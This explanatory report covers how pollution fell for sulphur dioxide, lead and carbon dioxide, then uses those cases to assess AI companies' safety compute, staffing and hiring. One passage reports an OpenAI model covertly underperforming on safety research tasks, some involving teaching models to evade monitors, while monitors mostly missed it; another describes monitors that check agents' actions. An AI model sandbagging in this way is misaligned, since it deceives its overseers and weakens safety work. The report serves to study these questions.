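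Weber and Matthews reached a gloomier conclusion than Levinson because they measured something different. They found that the pollution from making America's imports grew much faster than the pollution from making its exports between 1997 and 2004. They used the exporting countries' actual emission rates, whereas Levinson estimated how much the same goods would have polluted if Americans had made them. The two findings can both be true, because America imported a cleaner mix of goods, but making a ton of steel caused more pollution in China than in Ohio. For the same reason, even balanced trade between a rich and a poor country causes more pollution in the poor one.

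Some evidence on individual companies points the other way. *Exporting Pollution*, which uses data on where multinationals emit carbon dioxide, finds that companies based in countries with strict environmental policies do their polluting in countries with weaker ones. The main cause was tighter policy at home rather than especially lenient policy abroad. So although relocation can't explain much of the improvement in American factories, a company with plants in many countries has more ways around a national rule than the industry averages suggest.

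### Sulphur dioxide

Most American sulphur dioxide came from coal-fired power plants. In the 1970s the government limited its concentration in local air, and power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high. Released at that height, the gas travelled tens or hundreds of miles and fell as acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes acid rain as largely a consequence of complying with the local limits. A researcher who measured only the air near the plants could have mistaken this movement downwind for a turning point in pollution.

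In 1990 Congress limited total emissions instead. The law covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, and set a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave power companies permits, one per ton, that they could use, sell or save. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and a company paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton it emitted without a permit. Nearly all the companies complied. Power-plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons.

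Companies could comply by fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas, or by burning coal with less sulphur. Low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana had become much cheaper to transport after Congress deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980 for reasons unrelated to the environment. The permit market also let each company choose the cheapest method for its own plants. Estimates of how much this saved compared with more rigid rules range from 15 to 90 percent.

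According to Schmalensee and Stavins, politicians wanted a cut large enough to satisfy environmental groups and a campaign promise by President George H. W. Bush, and stopped at about the point where further cuts were expected to become much more expensive. Nobody chose the cap by comparing the benefits of different limits. Some studies at the time predicted that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefit came from reducing fine particles in the air people breathe, and researchers understood the danger of these particles well only after the law had passed. The lakes and forests whose acidification had prompted the law recovered slowly.

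The country made an excellent investment in safety without knowing how good it was. Cheap abatement and a visible, though smaller, harm were enough to get the law passed. Later court decisions and new regulations destroyed the permit market, which had depended on the government keeping its rules in place.

### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. From the mid-1970s, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Because lead ruins a converter, the government required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. It also began to limit the lead in ordinary petrol. The government therefore first acted against lead partly to protect the converters.

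Evidence of harm to people then strengthened the case for removing lead from petrol. A national health survey found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol sales. This harm was unusually easy to demonstrate because a blood test shows a person's own exposure within weeks. The government cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

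Poorer countries stopped selling leaded petrol for cars at much lower incomes than the United States. India did so in 2000, when its income per person was less than $500, compared with about $30,000 in the United States when it imposed its ban. Most of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped by 2006, after a campaign supported by the United Nations. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

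By then the research was done, refiners knew how to replace lead, and carmakers were designing engines for unleaded fuel. A government had to regulate only a few refineries and importers, not millions of drivers. Lead is the clearest case in which the income at the turning point fell over time, because the countries that acted first had made phasing it out much cheaper and easier for everyone else.

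### Carbon dioxide

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, and much of the damage comes decades later. There is also no affordable filter for it, as an appendix to *Globalization and the Environment* explains, so to emit less, a power plant or factory mostly has to burn less fuel or a different fuel. The permit market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern states cut those emissions by 35 to 40 percent at the power plants it covered, but the plants' carbon dioxide emissions hardly changed.

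A country that pays to reduce carbon dioxide gets only a small part of the benefit. Joseph Shapiro told the American Economic Association that this makes it "easy for one country to wait for everybody else to act". The data for 1995 to 2009 fit that explanation. In most of the rich countries that Copeland and colleagues studied, nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 20 to 50 percent, while carbon dioxide emissions changed relatively little. Economies emitted much less carbon per dollar of output, but Copeland and colleagues doubt that environmental policy was the direct cause. More efficient production and the switch from coal to gas would have had the same effect.

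Since then, carbon emissions have clearly fallen in some rich countries. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions fell by about half between 1990 and 2022, while its economy grew by nearly 80 percent. These emissions figures count only what a country emits within its borders, so a country could lower them by importing steel instead of making it.

Copeland and colleagues estimated the emissions from making every traded product, including its parts and the electricity used. In 1995, making the goods rich countries imported caused about half a billion tons more carbon dioxide than making the goods they exported. By 2008 the difference was 1.5 billion tons, or about 5.5 percent of world emissions. The increase was large compared with the cuts rich countries had promised in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But emissions from China and other developing countries grew by about 6 billion tons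 over roughly the same period, so most of that growth did not come from supplying rich countries.

Net imports of carbon also don't prove that factories moved because of climate policy. Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found no evidence that American manufacturing had sent its greenhouse gas emissions abroad or taken in those of other countries. Counting imported goods makes the decline in rich countries' emissions smaller, but Le Quéré and colleagues (2019) identified 18 developed economies where emissions still fell between 2005 and 2015 on that measure.

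World carbon dioxide emissions had still not peaked in 2025. That November, the Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, projected that emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tons for the year. It also estimated that 35 countries had reduced their emissions over the past decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as a decade earlier. Some countries now have something like a Kuznets curve for carbon, but the climate responds to the world's total emissions.

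### Who gets the rules passed

If laws caused most of the fall in pollution, we still need to explain why some countries passed and enforced them earlier than others. Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, Inequality, and Pollution*, argued that the people who profit from pollution are usually richer and more powerful than the people it harms. They added measures of literacy, political rights and civil liberties to the international air and water data that Grossman and Krueger had used. In poorer countries, higher literacy and stronger rights were generally associated with a cleaner environment, and the apparent effect of income became weaker. The results for income inequality were inconsistent, so the study is better evidence that political power matters than that equal incomes do.

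Panayotou (1997), in *Demystifying the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, used sulphur dioxide readings from 30 countries to test whether pollution was related to the quality of government. Countries with better institutions had less pollution at low incomes and faster improvement at higher ones. Panayotou had no direct measure of environmental policy, so he used how well a country enforced contracts instead. A country that enforces contracts well probably enforces pollution limits well too, but it may also differ from other countries in many other ways.

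Dasgupta and colleagues argued in 2002 that developing countries could reach the turning point earlier, and with less pollution, than rich countries had. They pointed to cleaner technology from abroad and to forms of regulation that a government with few inspectors could manage. Indonesia, for instance, published a colour-coded rating of each factory's pollution, which let neighbours, customers and investors put pressure on the worst polluters. Lead pollution fits their argument well, but rising carbon emissions in Asia show that it doesn't apply to every pollutant.

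All this supports Arrow and colleagues' 1995 warning that economic growth is no substitute for environmental policy. They attributed past declines in pollution mainly to local reforms, such as new laws and economic incentives. They added that the incentive to pass such reforms is weak when pollution harms poor people, other countries or future generations.

Recent evidence on companies supports the same conclusion. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) tracked toxic releases from American industrial sites between 1993 and 2023. Releases grew faster at sites whose parent companies had higher sales, and this held throughout the period even as regulation and technology changed. Between 1998 and 2017, releases also grew faster where the parent company held more cash. These are correlations, and a company may hold cash because it is about to expand. But they don't support the idea that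 a company with spare money will spend it on polluting less.

### Conditions for a turning point

Five conditions were more or less present when sulphur dioxide and lead pollution fell. Few of them held for carbon dioxide, so they are a useful checklist for other dangers, including those from AI.

| Condition | Sulphur dioxide in the United States | Lead in petrol | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
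| The harm is visible and measured | Partly: people knew about acid rain, but not the much larger harm to health | Yes, through blood tests | Scientists can measure it, but much of the harm comes decades later |
| The victims have political power | Yes: they lived in the same country and had organised support | Mostly: drivers' own families breathed the fumes | Many live abroad or have not been born |
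| Abatement is affordable | Yes: scrubbers and low-sulphur coal | Yes: other ways of making petrol | Only partly: there is no cheap filter, and replacing fuels takes decades |
| Governments can enforce the rules | Yes: continuous monitoring and automatic fines | Yes: there were few refineries to inspect | Within some countries, but hardly between them |
| Polluters can't easily move away | Yes: power plants have to be connected to their customers | Yes: the rules applied to all petrol sold in the country | Partly: some factories can move, and their emissions do the same harm anywhere |

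Three pollutants are too few to show that every condition is necessary, or that all five together are enough. Wealth makes some of the conditions easier to meet, since a rich country can afford scrubbers, laboratories and inspectors. It does much less to give victims in other countries or future generations a say in the rules, and it may give polluters more money to oppose them.

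## How much compute and money AI companies put into safety

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about their safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to one safety problem. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing during a week in July. These percentages come from different companies and are shares of different totals, so they don't show that safety's share has fallen. But Anthropic's total computing power has grown so quickly that the amount it uses for safety has almost certainly risen a great deal.

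### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the problem within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Its members included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had applied the Kuznets curve to catastrophic risk three years earlier.

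OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". This was a fixed amount based on what the company had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing as the company grew. OpenAI never explained how it would spread the amount over the four years, according to a person familiar with the team cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

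The difference is large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion. The table shows what share of OpenAI's compute the pledge would have represented if the company's total compute had tripled every year from July 2023.

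| Reading of the pledge | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have delivered most of the pledge in the fourth year with well under 1 percent of its computing. The pledge was larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, because the 20 percent would then have applied to some of the later growth in its computing.

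About six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than that. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

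Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike complained publicly of similar problems when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". However, OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to a single team, and had expected many teams to contribute. A small budget for the Superalignment team therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, although Kahn mentions no other team that used the rest.

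The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. In May 2024, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman said that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model", and that the company would concentrate on rigorous testing.

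OpenAI's computing power grew greatly throughout this period. If Kahn's sources are right, this growth didn't make the company more willing to give chips to long-term safety research, because teams on other projects wanted the same chips. Since there was no agreed way to calculate how much computing power OpenAI had promised, the safety team had little to appeal to once its most powerful supporter had left.

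### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. The company had measured how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well it oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

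Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The total excludes the compute that runs Claude for customers. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to change if developers agree to slow down.

A single week is a short time over which to measure safety's share of compute, because the share changes when large training runs start or end. If safety uses 6 of a company's 100 units of compute and the company starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share drops to 4 percent even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. The share rises when a large run ends. Measuring several weeks spread over a year would give a better average, and a second measurement in 2027 would give some evidence of the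 trend.

Anthropic also cautions that the share of compute spent on safety doesn't directly represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A researcher studying the inside of a finished model might use a few chips for a month, while training the next model takes many thousands, so Anthropic could hire a hundred more safety researchers and hardly change the 6 percent.

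The figure also depends on what Anthropic classes as safety work. If a tenth of the other 94 percent went to training that makes Claude both more useful and less dangerous, counting it as safety would raise the share to about 15 percent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead class doubtful work as capabilities research. They want a definition that could be used to limit how fast companies improve their models, and a company facing such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel its research as safety. The same project could therefore count as safety or capabilities research, depending on the purpose of the classification.

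Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose and the chip-hours it used. They argue that auditors could then keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check spending on capabilities research, which takes 66 percent of compute in their invented example of a company that isn't slowing down. It would be little use for checking a safety share of a few percent, because the error could be as big as the share.

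For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's own count. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data so that they can monitor measures such as these. A November assessment by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, suggests that the evaluators may see much more than they can publish. METR examined how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

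The company in Gan's model of compute allocation starts by devoting about 9 percent of its research compute to safety, which is far too little in that model. Anthropic's 6 percent would look less reckless if the dangers were smaller than Gan assumed.

### Why the safety level has almost certainly risen

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 92 times as much. Its spending on compute for safety would have fallen over that period only if safety's share of compute had dropped to less than about 1/92 of what it was. If that share had been 20 percent in 2023, for example, it would have to be below about 0.22 percent now.

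Anthropic's yearly spending on safety compute depends on what share of the $40 billion goes to research and development, which its safety estimate doesn't include. Multiplying the full $40 billion by 6 percent to get $2.4 billion would be wrong, because the $40 billion includes serving customers and the 6 percent applies only to research and development. The table gives the spending for three possible values of that share, assuming that the week in July was typical.

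| Research and development's share of all compute | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute per year | Compared with all of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.1% | $0.43 billion | The same |
| 50% | 3.0% | $1.2 billion | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 4.2% | $1.7 billion | 3.9 times |

So if research takes more than 18 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, safety work now uses more compute than the whole company did in 2023, which means safety compute has grown even if all of Anthropic's compute went to safety that year. Research very probably does take more than 18 percent, since it is likely a large part of the 73 percent or more that, by Gan's calculation, did not go to serving paying customers.

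The amount a company spends on safety can rise even as safety's share of its spending falls. The amount of compute Anthropic devotes to safety would have risen whether safety's share of its research compute in 2023 was 3 percent or 30 percent. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year. At that pace, OpenAI could halve safety's share every year and still increase the amount by 50 percent annually.

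### What the accounts reveal

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, a prospectus for potential shareholders filed on 26 October 2026, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. They may therefore give up profit for safety, but the duty doesn't specify how much.

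Anthropic's structure also protects such a choice from outside investors. After the share sale, a company owned by its seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Airlines and factories seem to have cut safety work when they were close to missing a profit target, and Anthropic's founders should be freer than most managers to miss one. But they might not choose to, because founders and employees also lose money when the share price falls.

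Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, was disappointed by Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

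Companies write prospectuses for investors, who may not want to hear how much profit they might lose, so Anthropic's prospectus could understate its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company doesn't fully maximise its profits. But Anthropic's position on slowing down fits the racing models well. It is willing to let evaluators in, which hardly affects its lead, but unwilling to delay on its own because it could lose the lead altogether.

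Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion in operating profit. If half its compute goes to research, safety compute costs about $300 million a quarter, so doubling it would take about a sixth of that profit. Anthropic would also have to get the chips, which might matter more to the company than the money.

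Anthropic can't freely spend all of its $131 billion in cash, because it has promised to buy about $800 billion of compute in the coming years. That is six times its cash and about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped growing, the company could quickly go from rich to short of money, and studies of other industries suggest that safety suffers most in that situation.

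Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of the industry's financial records, reports OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. It lost $20.92 billion on its operations, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, mostly because accounting rules count a rise in the value of securities it had issued to investors as a cost. A net loss like this is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar paper loss of about $80 billion for a period in which the business brought in more cash than it spent.

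These headline figures don't separate safety from other costs. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense but don't define a category for safety research. Companies must also disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, but as Cape Fear Advisors stress, the company itself first judges what meets that standard. Investors may well care much less about how many chips the interpretability team has than about whether an accident could ruin the business.

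Outside analysts can't work out how much these companies spend on safety. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but safety spending is spread across all four categories. For Anthropic, Epoch can't even separate the cost of staff. Its sources do show that Anthropic's finances changed quickly. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and similar items, on revenue of $4.5 billion. By the first half of 2026, its cash flow was positive. This change would be a good test of whether a company devotes a larger share to safety once it stops losing money, but the test would need a safety figure from 2025 to compare with the one from July 2026.

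Outsiders also don't know how Google and Meta divide their computing between their frontier AI laboratories and their other businesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its estimates of who uses the world's AI chips. If either company published the amount of compute it used for safety, outsiders couldn't confidently calculate what share of its frontier AI compute that was. The same is true of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, notes that SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and that investors expect OpenAI to follow next year. SpaceX's accounts cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. They also include the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic, a competitor, pays for computing capacity, so even the chips that a developer owns may be used for another company's research.

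Several websites offer complete breakdowns of AI companies' budgets, some written largely by language models. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, for example, puts Anthropic's safety spending at 5 to 8 percent of its costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, and its competitors' at 1 to 3 percent. Its table lists safety, staff and compute separately, but safety spending goes almost entirely to staff and compute, so it is unclear what the safety line includes.

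Estimates like these can't be used as evidence. A language model asked for a budget will produce plausible numbers whether or not anyone has measured them, and other websites may then copy the numbers until they appear to have several sources. Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't confirm the 5 to 8 percent range, because it is a share of research compute and the range is a share of all costs. A company could easily put 6 percent of its research compute into safety without spending 5 to 8 percent of its total costs on it.

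### When AI does the safety research

AI agents now do some safety research, which makes it harder to judge effort from either compute or staff. In 2023, the first goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The 20 percent pledge made sense as part of this plan, since automated research would require more spending on chips than on salaries.

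AI agents doing safety research have so far needed little compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. They recovered 97 percent of the target performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. The agents' compute cost about $18,000, which is what Anthropic spends on compute about every 14 seconds at its third-quarter rate.

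The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week, and the task had a clear score. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported stronger results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These problems could also be measured, so an agent could try many solutions and keep whichever worked best. It is much harder to score research on a danger that nobody yet knows how to detect.

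On problems of the first kind, a small share of compute could produce a great deal of safety research, and 6 percent would understate the effort. But the same agents also speed up capabilities research, and if they help both equally, safety research won't advance relative to capabilities research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic estimated this by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then having Claude investigate how much of each kind of task AI did and a separate copy of Claude assign the grades.

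How much a small compute share holds back safety research depends on whether it is short of researchers or of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

up to a constant, where labour includes work by AI. If the formula also held for safety, agents that multiplied the labour by ten would speed up progress about 3.5 times without any more compute for experiments. Doubling the compute alone would speed it up by only 37 percent.

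METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks AI caused less than half, because a company whose researchers get through more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If Tadepalli is right, cheap AI labour makes chips for experiments more valuable. A safety team that gained hundreds of agents but few chips would then soon be waiting for compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

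AI agents may also do worse work on safety than on capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16 percent when they were framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

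If agents underperformed this much on all safety research, a company would need 1.6 times as much of it to get the same result, and a 6 percent share would achieve only what 3.75 percent should. That is probably too pessimistic, because an earlier OpenAI model showed almost no gap, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. But a company that measures safety effort by compute would count the full amount regardless of how hard the agent worked.

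Agents also create new safety work because they have to be monitored. In August 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Other monitors flag about 100,000 conversation records each week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. The compute used for this monitoring grows with the number of agents, so a company that ran ten times as many agents could report a large increase in safety compute without monitoring any of them more carefully.

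## Safety staff, hiring and published research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ at least several hundred safety staff, probably a few percent of their combined workforce. The number has probably grown as the companies got richer, except at xAI. It is much harder to tell whether safety's share of the workforce has grown, because the companies with the largest safety teams don't disclose how many people work in them.

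### Estimates from outside

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone who focuses on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The underlying count, which Olson called "a rough estimate", was about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or 3.4 percent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news website. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. It objects that the count never defines a safety role, which could mean alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, policing users or writing policy.

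If the figures for OpenAI and xAI come from the same count, that leaves about 170 people for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. That seems inconsistent with Axios' *Help wanted*, a July 2026 story in which Anthropic put its own safety staff in the "hundreds", which implies at least 200. Anthropic may have hired many people between March and July. It may also have used a broader definition, since the story was about analysts who stop customers from getting help with explosives, scams and cybercrime.

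Olson compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. In July, OpenAI advertised a job researching biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. If all 373 people earned the midpoint of that range, their base pay would total about $138 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in about 30 hours. But Anthropic's safety compute probably costs more than $430 million a year, so counting staff can leave out most of a company's safety spending.

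McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated the number of safety researchers at each organisation, counting only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese inferred some of the numbers from companies' planned and published research. When one reader expressed surprise at the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese agreed that they could be too low, because both companies had grown quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

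These part-time contributors could matter a great deal. If a company has 50 full-time safety researchers and 400 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety, the engineers do as much safety work as 40 full-time researchers, but a count of safety teams leaves them out.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese's list of governance and policy staff included Google DeepMind but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. McAleese offered to add more companies. Unless McAleese also corrected the counts for earlier years, this would make the field appear to grow even if nobody had hired anyone.

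### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies how many full-time technical staff work in each of their safety research teams. It asks them to count each person once, under that person's main team. The counts would be fairly comparable across companies if more companies answered.

In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, only xAI gave staff numbers. It reported three people who worked on both safety research and practical safeguards, and one who worked on product safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, replied that the matter was confidential. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai answered but xAI did not. The table also includes answers from the July 2026 edition.

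| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mentioned teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | Left the question blank | Left the question blank |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Named teams, no number |
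| xAI | 4 | Left the question blank | No survey response |
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |

Z.ai counted different staff in its two answers, so the apparent decrease in its team's size may not be real. In December it included staff who evaluate its models and staff who do post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. In July 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. A team of 25 would also fit the answer "10 or more".

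In 2025 Z.ai reported at least five times as many technical safety staff as xAI, though it had far less money. If wealth were the main influence on safety staffing, xAI should have had more. Post-training probably explains some of the difference, since Z.ai would need it to sell its models even if it cared nothing about safety. Chinese rules on model output also give Z.ai a reason to hire product safety staff.

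### OpenAI and xAI over time

OpenAI had about 30 safety researchers in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and a much weaker source than a company record. About 25 people remained on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it that May. The similar numbers suggest that the wiki's figure includes researchers who studied long-term dangers but not people who worked on the everyday safety of ChatGPT.

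Two sources give rough figures for total headcount. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February, according to Olson's column *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), which put OpenAI's workforce at double that. OpenAI planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of the year, according to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned Intelligibberish article.

| Date | Safety staff | All employees | Safety share |
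|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 30 | More than 600 | Less than 5% |
| March 2026 | About 200 | About 4,000 | About 5% |
| End of 2026, if OpenAI met its plan and hired no more safety staff | About 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |

The number of people working on safety at OpenAI has probably risen, though some of the increase from 30 to 200 must come from counting more kinds of work. The reported share of staff working on safety has also risen, but this increase is much less reliable. If OpenAI had 1,000 employees in early 2024, its 30 researchers were 3 percent of its staff. If another 20 people were working on product safety, the true share was already 5 percent, the same as in 2026, and if there were 40, the share has fallen since.

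The planned expansion was a test of whether OpenAI's safety staff would grow in step with the company. OpenAI would have needed about 400 safety staff by the end of 2026 to keep them at 5 percent of its workforce.

The number of safety staff at xAI and their share of its workforce both seem to have fallen. The company reported four safety staff in July 2025 and had two or three by March 2026, according to reports. Their share therefore fell unless xAI lost at least a quarter of its workforce over that period. One resignation makes a large difference to numbers this small, but the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in July 2026, and advised it to build a substantial one. A lack of money doesn't explain this, because xAI was never short of investors.

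In July 2026, Anthropic claimed to have hundreds of safety staff. Two hundred would have been 10 percent of its workforce in February, but the workforce had probably grown by July. Without an earlier count that uses the same definition, we can't tell whether its safety staffing has grown or shrunk.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI agents do more of the research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

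### What the companies are hiring for

Job postings show where companies are hiring, even when they won't disclose their staff numbers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an Epoch AI study, covers positions open in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Many of the new roles were for engineers who help business customers use AI. Research made up only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

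OpenAI also had 21 openings for designing its own chips, about 3 percent of its total. That implies about 700 openings, including nearly 200 in sales and about 50 in research.

If OpenAI filled 4,000 new jobs in these proportions, it would hire about 280 researchers. To keep safety staff at 5 percent of the company, it would need 200 more, so most of the new researchers would have to work on safety unless it also hired safety staff outside research, such as analysts who look for misuse. Still, hiring like this was more likely to lower the company's safety share than raise it.

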